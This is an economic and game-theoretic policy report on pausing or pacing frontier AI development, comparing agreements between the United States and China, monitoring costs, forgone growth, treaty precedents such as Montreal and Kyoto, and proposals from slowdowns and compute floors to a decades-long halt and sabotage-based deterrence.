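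The main assumption that favors a pause is that the delay lasts only a year. If a pause might become permanent, the calculation has to include the chance of losing everything AI could have offered, and the threshold for justifying a pause could rise sharply.

### Would the time make AI safer?

A pause can remove risk only if what people learn or build during it outweighs the risk from any extra months that dangerous models are in use. The same condition applies in the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026).

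*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that adds pauses to Jones's model, shows that the effect of a pause depends heavily on how fast safety work reduces risk. It assumes that AI brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and that six months of safety work lowers that risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause helps only if the value of extra income falls slowly as people get richer and either people discount the future very little or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. In the best case it raises total welfare by about 3.3 percent, but in others it lowers it by around 0.4 percent.

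In the post's model, people who care less about extra income have less reason to pause, which seems to contradict the break-even table. The likely explanation is that they would run AI for only a few years, because their gains would soon run out. A pause would then remove little risk. In the table, by contrast, AI arrives once and stays, and all its risk comes at the start.

Nobody has measured how much safer AI would be after a year's pause. Researchers could use the time to test existing models, improve the methods for controlling them and secure their computer systems, as OpenAI did during its 11-day pause. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable models, which researchers couldn't study if the pause prevented anyone from building them. This is a good argument for pausing late, though a late pause requires someone to recognise the right moment and stop.

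Delay also changes who develops the technology. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that slower AI development gives society more time to deal with other problems AI will bring, but probably lets authoritarian countries control more of the future. A pause could therefore lower the risk of extinction and still leave the survivors worse off. None of the models includes this possibility.

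### Whose lives count?

Counting future generations usually strengthens the case for a short pause. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a one-year delay would make most of them only slightly poorer. In Jones's spending model, giving modest weight to one future generation as large as today's population raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Both percentages are probably too high, for the reason given above, but it makes sense that counting a future generation raises them.

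One result in *The A.I. Dilemma* seems to show the opposite. With η at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI has no health benefits. If AI halves the death rate, however, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. This happens because fewer deaths and as many births make the population grow faster forever, and Jones's planner values every additional person. When Jones instead fixes the number of births and doubles the length of life, the acceptable risk is at most 50 percent.

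Both figures come from comparing the use of AI now with never using it. They are strong arguments against a permanent ban, but they provide little evidence about a short delay, after which future generations would still get their longer lives.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. Anyone who agrees should accept a year's delay for a smaller cut in risk than Jones requires.

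### Can the risk estimates bear this weight?

Estimates of extinction risk vary much more than the break-even thresholds. Growiec and Prettner list guesses from 0 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI). Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given figures of about 10 to 25 percent. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9 percent, most of it from AI, but if humanity did go extinct, no one would be left to penalize forecasts that were too low. Jones calls the annual risks in his simpler model "completely made up".

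If the true risk is 5 percent, the lower of the median answers from AI researchers, a one-year delay has to remove between about a hundredth and a little over half of it to meet the thresholds. If the risk is 1 percent, no delay could meet the thresholds of 1.3 points or more, because they exceed the total risk. Even if everyone agreed on the total, a government would still need to know how much of it a pause would remove, and surveys of the total risk don't measure that.

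The risk estimates also depend on the growth forecasts because, as Jones points out, AI is most likely to be dangerous if it is powerful enough to transform living standards. If someone expects AI to add half a percentage point to growth, a tiny cut in risk is enough to justify a pause, but they may reasonably doubt that such limited AI could kill everyone. Someone who expects explosive growth needs a larger cut, but there is probably much more risk to remove.

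## When would two rival states both gain from restraint?

If one country pauses alone, a rival can overtake it, so the United States and China would probably pause only together. Each would have to expect a better outcome inside the agreement than outside it, and neither could stand to gain by secretly breaking it. The economist Gan (2026) gives a worked example in *Agreements Have a Clock* in which both conditions hold for about 19 months. The example leaves out the growth lost to a pause. Including a fairly small loss shortens the agreement, and a larger one prevents it, but how large that loss must be depends on how dangerous each government thinks a race would be.

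### Joining and cheating

A state meets the participation condition if it expects to be better off inside an agreement than it would be if it refused. If refusing means that both countries race, a pause that slows growth may still be the better choice. The condition is harder to meet in treaties among many countries, because a country that stays out can still benefit from the others' restraint, whereas one refusal usually ends an agreement between two rivals.

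A state can benefit from joining an agreement to pause and still want to cheat, because its best outcome may be to continue in secret while the other side pauses. If both sides reason this way, both race and end up worse off than if they had paused (economists call this a prisoner's dilemma). The agreement must therefore also meet a no-cheating condition, under which each state expects to gain no more from a secret advance than from complying, given the chance of getting caught.

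Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips that can prove how their owners use them, give a simple version of this condition:

```
Value of winning the race × (1 − chance of catastrophe)
   × chance that the first to cheat wins   <   1
```

Suppose continued cooperation is worth 1 to a country and losing the race is worth nothing. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a country gains from cheating only if its chance of winning is at least 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold is 56 percent. If the growth lost in a pause makes cooperation worth 10 percent less, the first threshold falls from 74 to 67 percent (own arithmetic), so lost growth makes a pause more tempting to break.

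### Gan's agreement game

Gan models a leader and a follower, each of which can pause or advance. A country values survival at 1 and full control over the world that advanced AI creates at another 4. If both countries do the same thing, each gets half of the control. A country that advances while the other waits gets all of it. The payoffs are:

```
Both pause:                       (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2  =  2.5
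Both advance:                     (1 − 0.4) × (1 + 2) − 0.8  =  1.0
Advance while the rival pauses:   (1 − 0.2) × (1 + 4) − 0.8  =  3.2
Pause while the rival advances:   (1 − 0.2) × (1 + 0) − 0.2  =  0.6
```

The first bracket in each line is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the last number is what the country spends on developing AI or on pausing. Each country is better off by 1.5 in a joint pause than in a race. Of this gain, 0.9 comes from lower catastrophe risk (0.3 × 3) and 0.6 from lower spending.

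Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control, and describes the other national values as illustrative. If full control were worth less than twice as much as survival, a state would gain less from advancing secretly than from complying, even if nobody ever checked (own arithmetic). Inspections are therefore needed in this example because it assumes that governments value control so highly.

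Inspections cost money, and each country will pay at most what it gains from the agreement. Suppose inspectors detect a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. When they do, the other country resumes development and both race. The agreement works if some value of m is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to afford:

```
Needed to deter cheating:   m  ≥  ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / response window
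Affordable:                 m  ≤  (2.5 − 1.0) / 27
```

The response window is the number of months a country has to act before a secret advance overtakes it. Each unit of m costs 27. With a 12-month window, deterrence costs each country 0.86, leaving it 0.64 better off than in a race. If the window is shorter than 6.9 months, deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth.

This standard of deterrence is low, because it makes cheating a bad bet on average but inspectors would catch only 32 percent of secret programmes in time. A government might well want to hold a rival's chance of success to 10 percent. By the same formulas, doing so would take six times as much monitoring and cost 5.2, more than three times the entire gain (own arithmetic).

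### Why the time to respond runs out

In Gan's main scenario, the leader could pause alone for 12 months before the follower catches up. The follower starts only six months behind, but 81 percent of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, so it slows down as the gap closes and there is less to copy. If the leader spends those 12 months working on safety, the risk of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent. A 12-month joint pause reduces the risk only slightly more, to 27 percent, but a joint pause can last longer, and 24 months reduces the risk to 7 percent.

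These figures assume that the first country to finish developing top-level AI also ends the danger from the other country's programme. If that danger remains, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent risk. Much of the benefit of an agreement therefore depends on what happens after it ends.

During the pause both countries keep building data centres. Their compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later in the pause has more chips and needs less time to catch up, even though the leader's visible lead hasn't changed.

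| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. The agreement would stop being worthwhile earlier, after month 10.9, if restarting development after a breach were delayed by two months, or if compute doubled every three months.

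If the two countries also froze their stocks of chips, the time the follower needs would stay at 12 months. But a chip freeze limits both research and the AI services that companies can sell, so it adds to the economic cost of the pause. Committing both countries to equal safety research is probably cheaper. Gan estimates that this commitment would make cooperation safe enough to extend the agreement to month 25.5.

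Rivals of similar strength have less time for an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

Timing matters only if a temporary lead is worth having. In Gan's calculation, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts with much better research capacity and still reaches top-level AI first. A government that cared only about who finishes first would have little to fear from that follower. To see a serious threat, a government would need to believe that a rival could use a brief lead to do lasting damage, for instance through a cyberattack.

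### Adding the growth a pause gives up

The costs in Gan's game are what a country spends on developing AI and on pausing, and they exclude forgone growth. Gan assumes that racing costs more than pausing, which would be false if pausing made a country give up more output than it saved on research. He acknowledges that choosing the length of a pause requires an estimate of the cost of delay.

Let f be the growth each country loses by pausing, measured in the same units as survival and control. A catastrophe would destroy this output anyway, so the expected loss is 0.9f. The payoff when both pause becomes:

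```
(1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2 − f) − 0.2  =  2.5 − 0.9f
```

The table shows what each country gains from a joint pause, before monitoring costs. All the figures except the original 1.5 are this report's calculations.

| Catastrophe risk if both race | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

With a 40 percent risk, both countries still gain when f is 1. With a 15 percent risk, the same loss makes both worse off than if they had raced. (The second row also assumes that the risk is no higher than 15 percent when only one country advances.)

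The gain from restraint must be large enough to cover the cost of monitoring. At a 40 percent risk, a growth loss of 0.1 shortens the agreement from about 19 months to 12, and a loss of 0.2 shortens it to about 5. Above 0.27, the agreement can't start. If monitoring cost half as much, that limit would rise to about 0.6. At a 15 percent risk and the original monitoring price, the agreement fails even if the pause doesn't reduce growth. All these figures are this report's own arithmetic.

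Whether 0.27 is a large loss depends on what governments value. An f of 1 means a loss equal to what the country's survival is worth to it, leaving control aside. If a government valued its citizens' lives as US regulators do, the break-even figures for a one-year delay would put f between 0.0005 and 0.027. A three-year delay would then put f at about 0.08 at most, and the agreement would last until at least month 14 (own arithmetic). A government that cares more about growth before the next election would put f much higher.

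The danger of a race can also be too great for the agreement to work. Gan tests the risks from his main scenario, 80 percent in a race and 2.3 percent after a full joint pause. At those risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. About six months of safety research lowers the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. When a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the states gain so little from cooperating that the agreement ends almost at once.

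An estimate of forgone growth therefore can't settle whether a country should join an agreement, because, as with the break-even thresholds, the decision also depends on how much danger its government sees. A government that expects little from AI would lose almost nothing by pausing, but it may see too little danger to pay for inspections. The hardest government to persuade would be one that expects enormous growth and hardly any risk, and one such government is enough to prevent an agreement.

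### Who loses most

The United States would probably bear the larger financial loss. It has the leading laboratories and most of the shareholders who would lose money when AI shares fell. Its strategic loss would be smaller, because a joint pause would preserve its lead.

The follower loses less money but has to accept second place for as long as the pause lasts. In Gan's game, it must stop both its own research and its copying of the leader's methods, which is its main source of progress. If a race would give the leader 55 percent of the control instead of half, the follower gains slightly less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, so the agreement ends at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it ends at month 2.9.

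Taiwan and South Korea could lose more than either rival relative to the size of their economies, because they make many of the chips and servers in American data centres. If a pause halved US spending on AI hardware from $900 billion a year, the earlier estimates of the import share imply that foreign suppliers would lose between $80 billion and $340 billion in sales. Taiwan and South Korea together produce roughly $3 trillion a year, so if they bore the whole loss, it would equal about 3 to 11 percent of their output (own arithmetic). The true figure should be lower, because other suppliers would bear some of the loss and part of what the two economies earn from a server pays for imported parts. It would be lower still if companies kept buying chips to run existing models.

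The United States and China could agree to a pause without either chip-exporting economy signing it, but either exporter could weaken it by selling chips to a third country that wanted to catch up. Both exporters would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, like everyone else. That gives them a reason to support the agreement, though not necessarily to pay for a large share of it.

### Side payments and shared access to models

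When an agreement benefits its members as a group but leaves one worse off, the others can pay that member to join. Suppose a pause costs the leader 0.5 in lost growth and the follower nothing. In the game with a 40 percent risk, the leader gains 1.05 and the follower 1.5, but the agreement fails because the leader has too little to lose by cheating. If the follower pays the leader 0.225 on the condition that both comply, each gains 1.275, which is just enough for the agreement to start (own arithmetic).

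A cheaper pause could still leave some countries worse off. In a debate over climate policy, Orszag and Dinan (2008), then at the Congressional Budget Office, accepted that a well-designed global system would lower the total cost of cutting emissions, but thought it much less likely to change which countries benefited. Similarly, a frontier pause that left existing models running would cost less overall, but Taiwan might still lose more than it gained.

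Payments have to be credible. *Financial Transfers* (2019), a model of long-term climate agreements, finds that countries face a trade-off if the payers can't commit in advance. A country that has already closed its AI laboratories has little leverage if the money stops. *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* models countries that know their own costs better than anyone else does. It supports signing before countries gain this knowledge, and finds that up-front payments from the countries that will later receive transfers help hold them to the contract. For AI, this suggests negotiating while it is still unclear who would lose most, and requiring deposits that countries forfeit if they cheat.

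The leader could compensate the follower for pausing by letting the follower's companies use the leader's best existing models. The follower would then get back some of the economic gain it gave up. The leader could either run the models in its own data centres and sell access, or hand over the models themselves.

The leader can easily cut off access it has sold, and a Chinese government would remember the sudden suspension of Claude Fable 5 when judging how much a promise of access was worth. Handing over the models is a much firmer commitment, but it narrows the gap between the two countries, which gives the leader less time to respond to cheating. Gan finds that the agreement between countries of equal capability and compute lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive advantage requires a 12-month lead, but never starts if a six-month lead is enough. Sharing models that are useful to businesses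 but add little to AI research would avoid some of this problem, though models that are useful to businesses often help AI research too.

### What Montreal and Kyoto show

Two environmental treaties offer evidence that national cost estimates affect which countries join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States championed the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol mainly because of the domestic costs and benefits officials expected from each.

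| Estimate for the United States | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (present value) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $21 billion | $325 billion (range $91 billion to $852 billion) |
| Benefit if all members comply | $3,575 billion | Well below the cost, in prominent estimates |
| Benefit if the US acts alone | $1,373 billion | Little |
| Senate vote | 80–2 in 1987 for strong action on ozone | Unanimous in 1997 against a treaty that harmed the US economy or exempted developing countries |

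The Montreal estimates came from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the Kyoto costs from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Montreal's estimated benefits are mostly skin cancer deaths avoided up to 2165, so their size depends on a low discount rate and a very long horizon. A separate global estimate, which stops in 2060, gives a net benefit of just over $900 billion, about a quarter of what the US agency expected for the United States alone. Both estimates still put the benefits far above the costs.

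The Reagan administration was divided over ozone controls until the President's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that their benefits far outweighed their costs. One senior participant called that study "a major break". Sunstein adds that officials' perceptions mattered more than the accuracy of the figures. For Kyoto, an early Clinton administration study estimated that a family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household. Sunstein considers the industry figure wildly inflated, but it received a great deal of publicity. Estimates of the cost of an AI pause vary even more, so governments could also choose figures that support the decision they prefer.

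CFC suppliers tried to protect their sales. Britain, where Imperial Chemical Industries was a major exporter, resisted strict controls in the 1980s. The company accepted controls once it saw it could make money from substitutes. American producers such as DuPont had already made progress on substitutes, and a worldwide agreement gave them a market. Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would have less to gain from a pause in AI development, unless companies bought more chips to run existing models.

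Poorer countries joined the Montreal Protocol because members combined payments with threats. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that by July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to a fund that covered developing countries' costs. Members also agreed to ban trade in the restricted chemicals with countries that stayed out, but they never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India had planned to expand its use of CFCs but signed in 1992 as its potential market shrank and members promised it money.

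The Kyoto Protocol secured participation mostly by setting weaker requirements. Russia's target allowed it to emit as much as it had in 1990, although its emissions had since fallen 30 percent, so it could sell the surplus permits. China and India had no limits. Canada agreed to cut its emissions by 6 percent, but in 2005 they were 30 percentage points above its target. The penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, but a country could negotiate an easier target for that period or miss it again.

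Barrett concludes that a treaty has to get countries to join, get them to comply, and require them to change their behavior substantially. Negotiators can easily achieve one or two of these if they give up the rest. A pause that exempted each country's most important laboratories might get both rivals to join and comply, but it would prevent very little.

Barrett acknowledges that ozone was an unusually easy case, because its loss harmed every country and substitutes for the chemicals were cheap. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, objects that climate change involves a much broader set of activities. The difference between the treaties may therefore owe as much to the problems themselves as to the estimates. Like ozone-depleting chemicals, frontier AI has few producers, which makes restrictions easier to negotiate. But it has no obvious substitute, so a pause could cost much more than switching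 refrigerants.

The most important difference is that the United States had no reason to break the Montreal Protocol, because it would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. In Gan's game, each country does best by advancing while its rival waits. Montreal is good evidence that payments and trade threats can win over countries that have little to gain, such as chip suppliers in a pause, but it offers much less guidance on how to stop two rivals from cheating each other.

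## What could rival states credibly be asked to give up?

The main proposals range from a rule that would take effect only if AI research became dangerous, to a halt that could last for decades. The most credible would slow the handover of AI research to AI systems while leaving existing models in use. New models would arrive months late, which would cost much less than a long halt, but inspectors would struggle to check compliance. Governments could also threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, but such threats deter a rival only if sabotage reliably works. So far the United States and China have agreed to talk and to report incidents, but neither has publicly offered to slow down.

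### From conditional limits to an extra year or two

IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a form of pacing that would cost almost nothing unless a danger appeared. A government would specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it reasons to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers or developing new applications, so customers might gain for a while. But the thresholds would concern what happens inside a laboratory, which a rival government can't easily see.

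In September 2026, Amodei asked for a slowdown without waiting for such a trigger. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI behave as its developers intend. Companies would keep training and selling models. Daniel Eth, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car.

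*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for legislation. Under its most specific proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would rather block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety improvements than cap compute, but he proposes no specific thresholds.

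Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the automation of white-collar work by only three and a half to five months, so governments that wanted a delay of a year or two would need longer waits or additional rules.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. Smaller research projects continue. The company can end these experiments when it likes, so a rival government can learn little from them about what the United States would accept.

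A slowdown of a year or two would outlast the American lead over China, which Amodei thinks is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Both countries would therefore have to slow down together, unless slower American progress also held China back. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it would, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This effect could be large at first, since the follower in Gan's scenario makes most of its early progress by copying.

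Amodei also wants to keep China behind. He supports restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists these conditions). China would be asked to give up as much time as the United States and also much of its chance to catch up, which is harder to accept.

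### Compute floors and a monthly risk cap

The AI Futures Project's options for domestic pacing include compute floors and a monthly risk cap. A compute floor reserves a minimum share of a company's computing power for purposes such as serving customers or safety research. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gives the example of a split of 80 percent for customers and 20 percent for research and development.

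Gan's model of an AI laboratory gives a rough idea of the effect. If the laboratory had to raise customers' share of its compute from 45 to 80 percent and kept 5 percent for safety, capability research would run at about 55 percent of full speed with the same total compute. Research that takes 18 months at full speed would take only about 25, because the laboratory's total compute keeps growing. Customers would receive about a third more value at first, until the lack of newer models outweighed the extra compute (own arithmetic from the simplified equations).

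The floor would therefore delay the benefits of better models while making existing AI cheaper or more plentiful. Inspectors could check compliance by measuring how much computing power goes to customers. The main loophole is that AI agents doing research use inference too, so a company could disguise its own research agents as customers.

A monthly risk cap limits the chance of catastrophe that a company may create each month. A company with more dangerous models would have to work more slowly or spend more on safety. The cap targets the harm directly, but nobody can measure the monthly risk. Two governments with different estimates would disagree about whether a company had broken the limit, and each would suspect the other of choosing a convenient number. A cap could work within one country, where a regulator's estimate is final, but it is a poor basis for a treaty.

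### Plan A

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. They first slow research down, then pause in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts. The pause can continue if researchers still can't make superintelligence safe.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, annual GDP growth in the scenario still reaches about 85 percent by 2032–33, and governments keep output from more than doubling in a year by issuing a limited number of tradable permits for compute. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the proceeds from the permits pay for a citizens' dividend. These figures show what the scenario's writers consider plausible and aren't estimates of what a pause would cost.

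The cost of the pause depends on how much people who are already very rich gain from becoming richer. Suppose consumption in 2035 is ten times today's and doubles every year during the five-year pause. If the value of extra income falls quickly as people get richer (η = 2 in the earlier formula), even infinite wealth over those five years would add less than 0.2 years of today's consumption to a person's wellbeing, or about $11,000 for an average American. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), if consumption would have quadrupled every year without the pause, the pause would cost about ten years of today's consumption (own arithmetic, without discounting). Neither figure includes lives lost. If superintelligence could cure diseases that expert-level AI could not, five years of extra deaths would probably be the largest cost.

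Plan A also asks governments to give up secrecy. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, so other countries could catch up. China would have good reason to like this, since it removes the American lead that Amodei wants to protect. American officials would have to believe that a race is dangerous enough to justify losing that lead.

Verification would cost little compared with any of the growth losses. Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

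The plan's greatest weakness follows from its low economic cost. As in Gan's game, the number of data centres keeps growing during the slowdown, and a country that broke the agreement could use them all. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a single secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, and that fear of this could tempt a government to move first. The danger matters much more to someone who thinks a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept AI progress fairly slow than to someone who expects a race to end in disaster anyway.

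Kokotajlo's remedy is to destroy the data centres built after the deal if it collapses. Five years of investment at the $900 billion a year that Goldman Sachs forecasts for US spending on AI would total $4.5 trillion (own arithmetic). The prospect of losing that investment would discourage cheating, much like the risk of forfeiting a deposit. But a government that had just caught its rival cheating would be very reluctant to destroy its own computers, so the promise to do so may not be credible.

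A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years. This would leave less computing power for anyone who broke the agreement to seize, but also less for customers, and chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would lose more sales.

Kokotajlo's group gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates that even if it did happen, the risk of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent.

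### A halt that could last decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, asks for the most. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with two example limits on training:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
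- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.

Smaller runs would remain unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. We calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. The chip limit would therefore make it very slow to secretly complete a training run large enough to be banned.

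The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine monitoring. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to check what they do. Barnett's study of algorithmic innovations suggests that chip limits alone would not be enough, since about half of the innovations could have been developed on eight H100s.

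People could keep using current AI, and companies could still develop safe, narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The restrictions on frontier development would last until researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years, among other conditions. Scher and colleagues say this could take decades.

At a 2 percent discount rate, postponing AI's further gains for 20 years costs about a third as much as never getting them, and at 5 percent, about 62 percent as much (own arithmetic). The closest published figure is Sytsma's estimate that a ban on agents until 2045 would cost between 1.2 and 2.8 years of GDP. It probably overstates the cost of this agreement's first 20 years, because companies could keep the AI agents they already have. The estimate also covers only the years to 2045, and the agreement could last longer.

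The US and China would have to enforce the halt everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before another country reached the frontier. The US and China would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and threaten those that refused with sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist.

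The table summarizes the proposals. The dollar figures are scaled from the earlier range of $0.4 trillion to $11 trillion for a one-year delay, and they overstate the cost where companies keep adopting existing models. The figures in the last column are this report's own calculations, except for Sytsma's.

| Proposal | What states or companies give up | Duration | What stays allowed | Estimate that applies |
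|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pacing | Dangerous kinds of automated AI research | Only after a threshold is crossed | Everything else | Close to zero before the trigger, then a delay cost |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Immediate use of new models in capability research | Repeats with each much more capable model | Training, sales, safety work | Delay of 3.5 to 5 months, $0.1–4.5 trillion |
| An extra year or two | Speed at the frontier | One to two years' delay | Training and sales, with more checks | Delay cost, $0.4–22 trillion |
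| 80/20 compute floor | More than half of the compute for capability research | While the rule lasts | More services for customers | Delay of about 7 months, $0.2–7 trillion |
| Plan A | Secrecy, the American lead, superintelligence | Until 2040 or later | Very fast growth, expert-level AI | Explosive-growth estimates, which depend mostly on η |
| MIRI agreement | Large training runs and frontier research | Possibly decades | Current AI, safe narrow systems | A lasting restriction; Sytsma's 1.2–2.8 years of GDP is the nearest figure |

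### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by spying and secretly spoiling training runs, then use cyberweapons against data centres or their power supplies, and finally bomb them.

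Rivals would have reason to attack a state that was building superintelligence, because that state could use it to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Each government knows this, so it holds back from building superintelligence. Ordinary AI products would not provoke an attack, so a state that held back would give up much less than in a full pause.

A state complies only if the gain it gives up is smaller than the damage it should expect:

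```
Forgone gain  <  chance of a successful attack × damage
```

A one-year delay costs about 8 percent of a year's GDP in Anthropic's substantial scenario and 32 percent in its extreme scenario. The damage an attacker would need to do depends on whether the state would keep the gain from not delaying after an attack. Sabotage that set the project back by a year would destroy that gain as well as the equipment, so the attacker would need to do less additional harm. The table gives this additional harm as a percentage of GDP (own arithmetic).

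| Chance of a successful attack | Gain of 8%, kept | Gain of 8%, destroyed | Gain of 32%, kept | Gain of 32%, destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 72 | 320 | 288 |
| 25% | 32 | 24 | 128 | 96 |
| 50% | 16 | 8 | 64 | 32 |
| 80% | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |

The threat of losing computers would rarely be enough by itself to deter a state. Two years of US spending on AI hardware at Goldman's forecast rate comes to about 6 percent of GDP. An attack that destroyed that much hardware and also wiped out the state's gain would need a 57 percent chance of success to deter a state that stood to gain 8 percent of GDP, and an 84 percent chance to deter one that stood to gain 32 percent.

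A larger prize doesn't simply weaken deterrence, however, because it also gives the rival more reason to attack. Suppose the rival expects to lose the same share of its GDP as the developer gains, and that an attack would cost it 10 percent of GDP in retaliation and lost trade. It attacks only if the loss it expects to prevent is larger than that. The results for two levels of reliability are:

| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Prize of 8% of GDP | Prize of 32% of GDP |
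|---|---|---|
| 50% | The rival doesn't attack, and the developer goes ahead | The rival attacks, and the developer goes ahead anyway |
| 90% | The rival doesn't attack, and the developer goes ahead | The rival would attack, so the developer holds back |

Deterrence works in only one of the four cases, where the prize is large and sabotage is reliable. With a large prize and unreliable sabotage, the two countries end up in open conflict, and the developer still finds the project worthwhile. The assumption that one country loses what the other gains is too strong for ordinary growth. China would lose little if AI made American hospitals more efficient, and might gain through trade. The motive to attack comes mainly from fear of domination or lost control, and GDP forecasts don't measure either.

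Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* that nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first at a research programme. Such a strike is closer to preventive war than to deterrence. A Chinese government might reasonably decide that bombing data centres in Texas was more dangerous than letting them run. American officials would know this, so they might not believe the threat.

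A rival also has to recognise a bid for dominance in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state could miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project by mistake. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who co-proposed the MIRI agreement, calls for an earlier limit that rivals can observe while they still have time to act. Timing becomes a greater concern after years of data-centre construction. If a secret project needed only a week, as Forethought fears, a rival would have no time to start with small acts of sabotage and then escalate.

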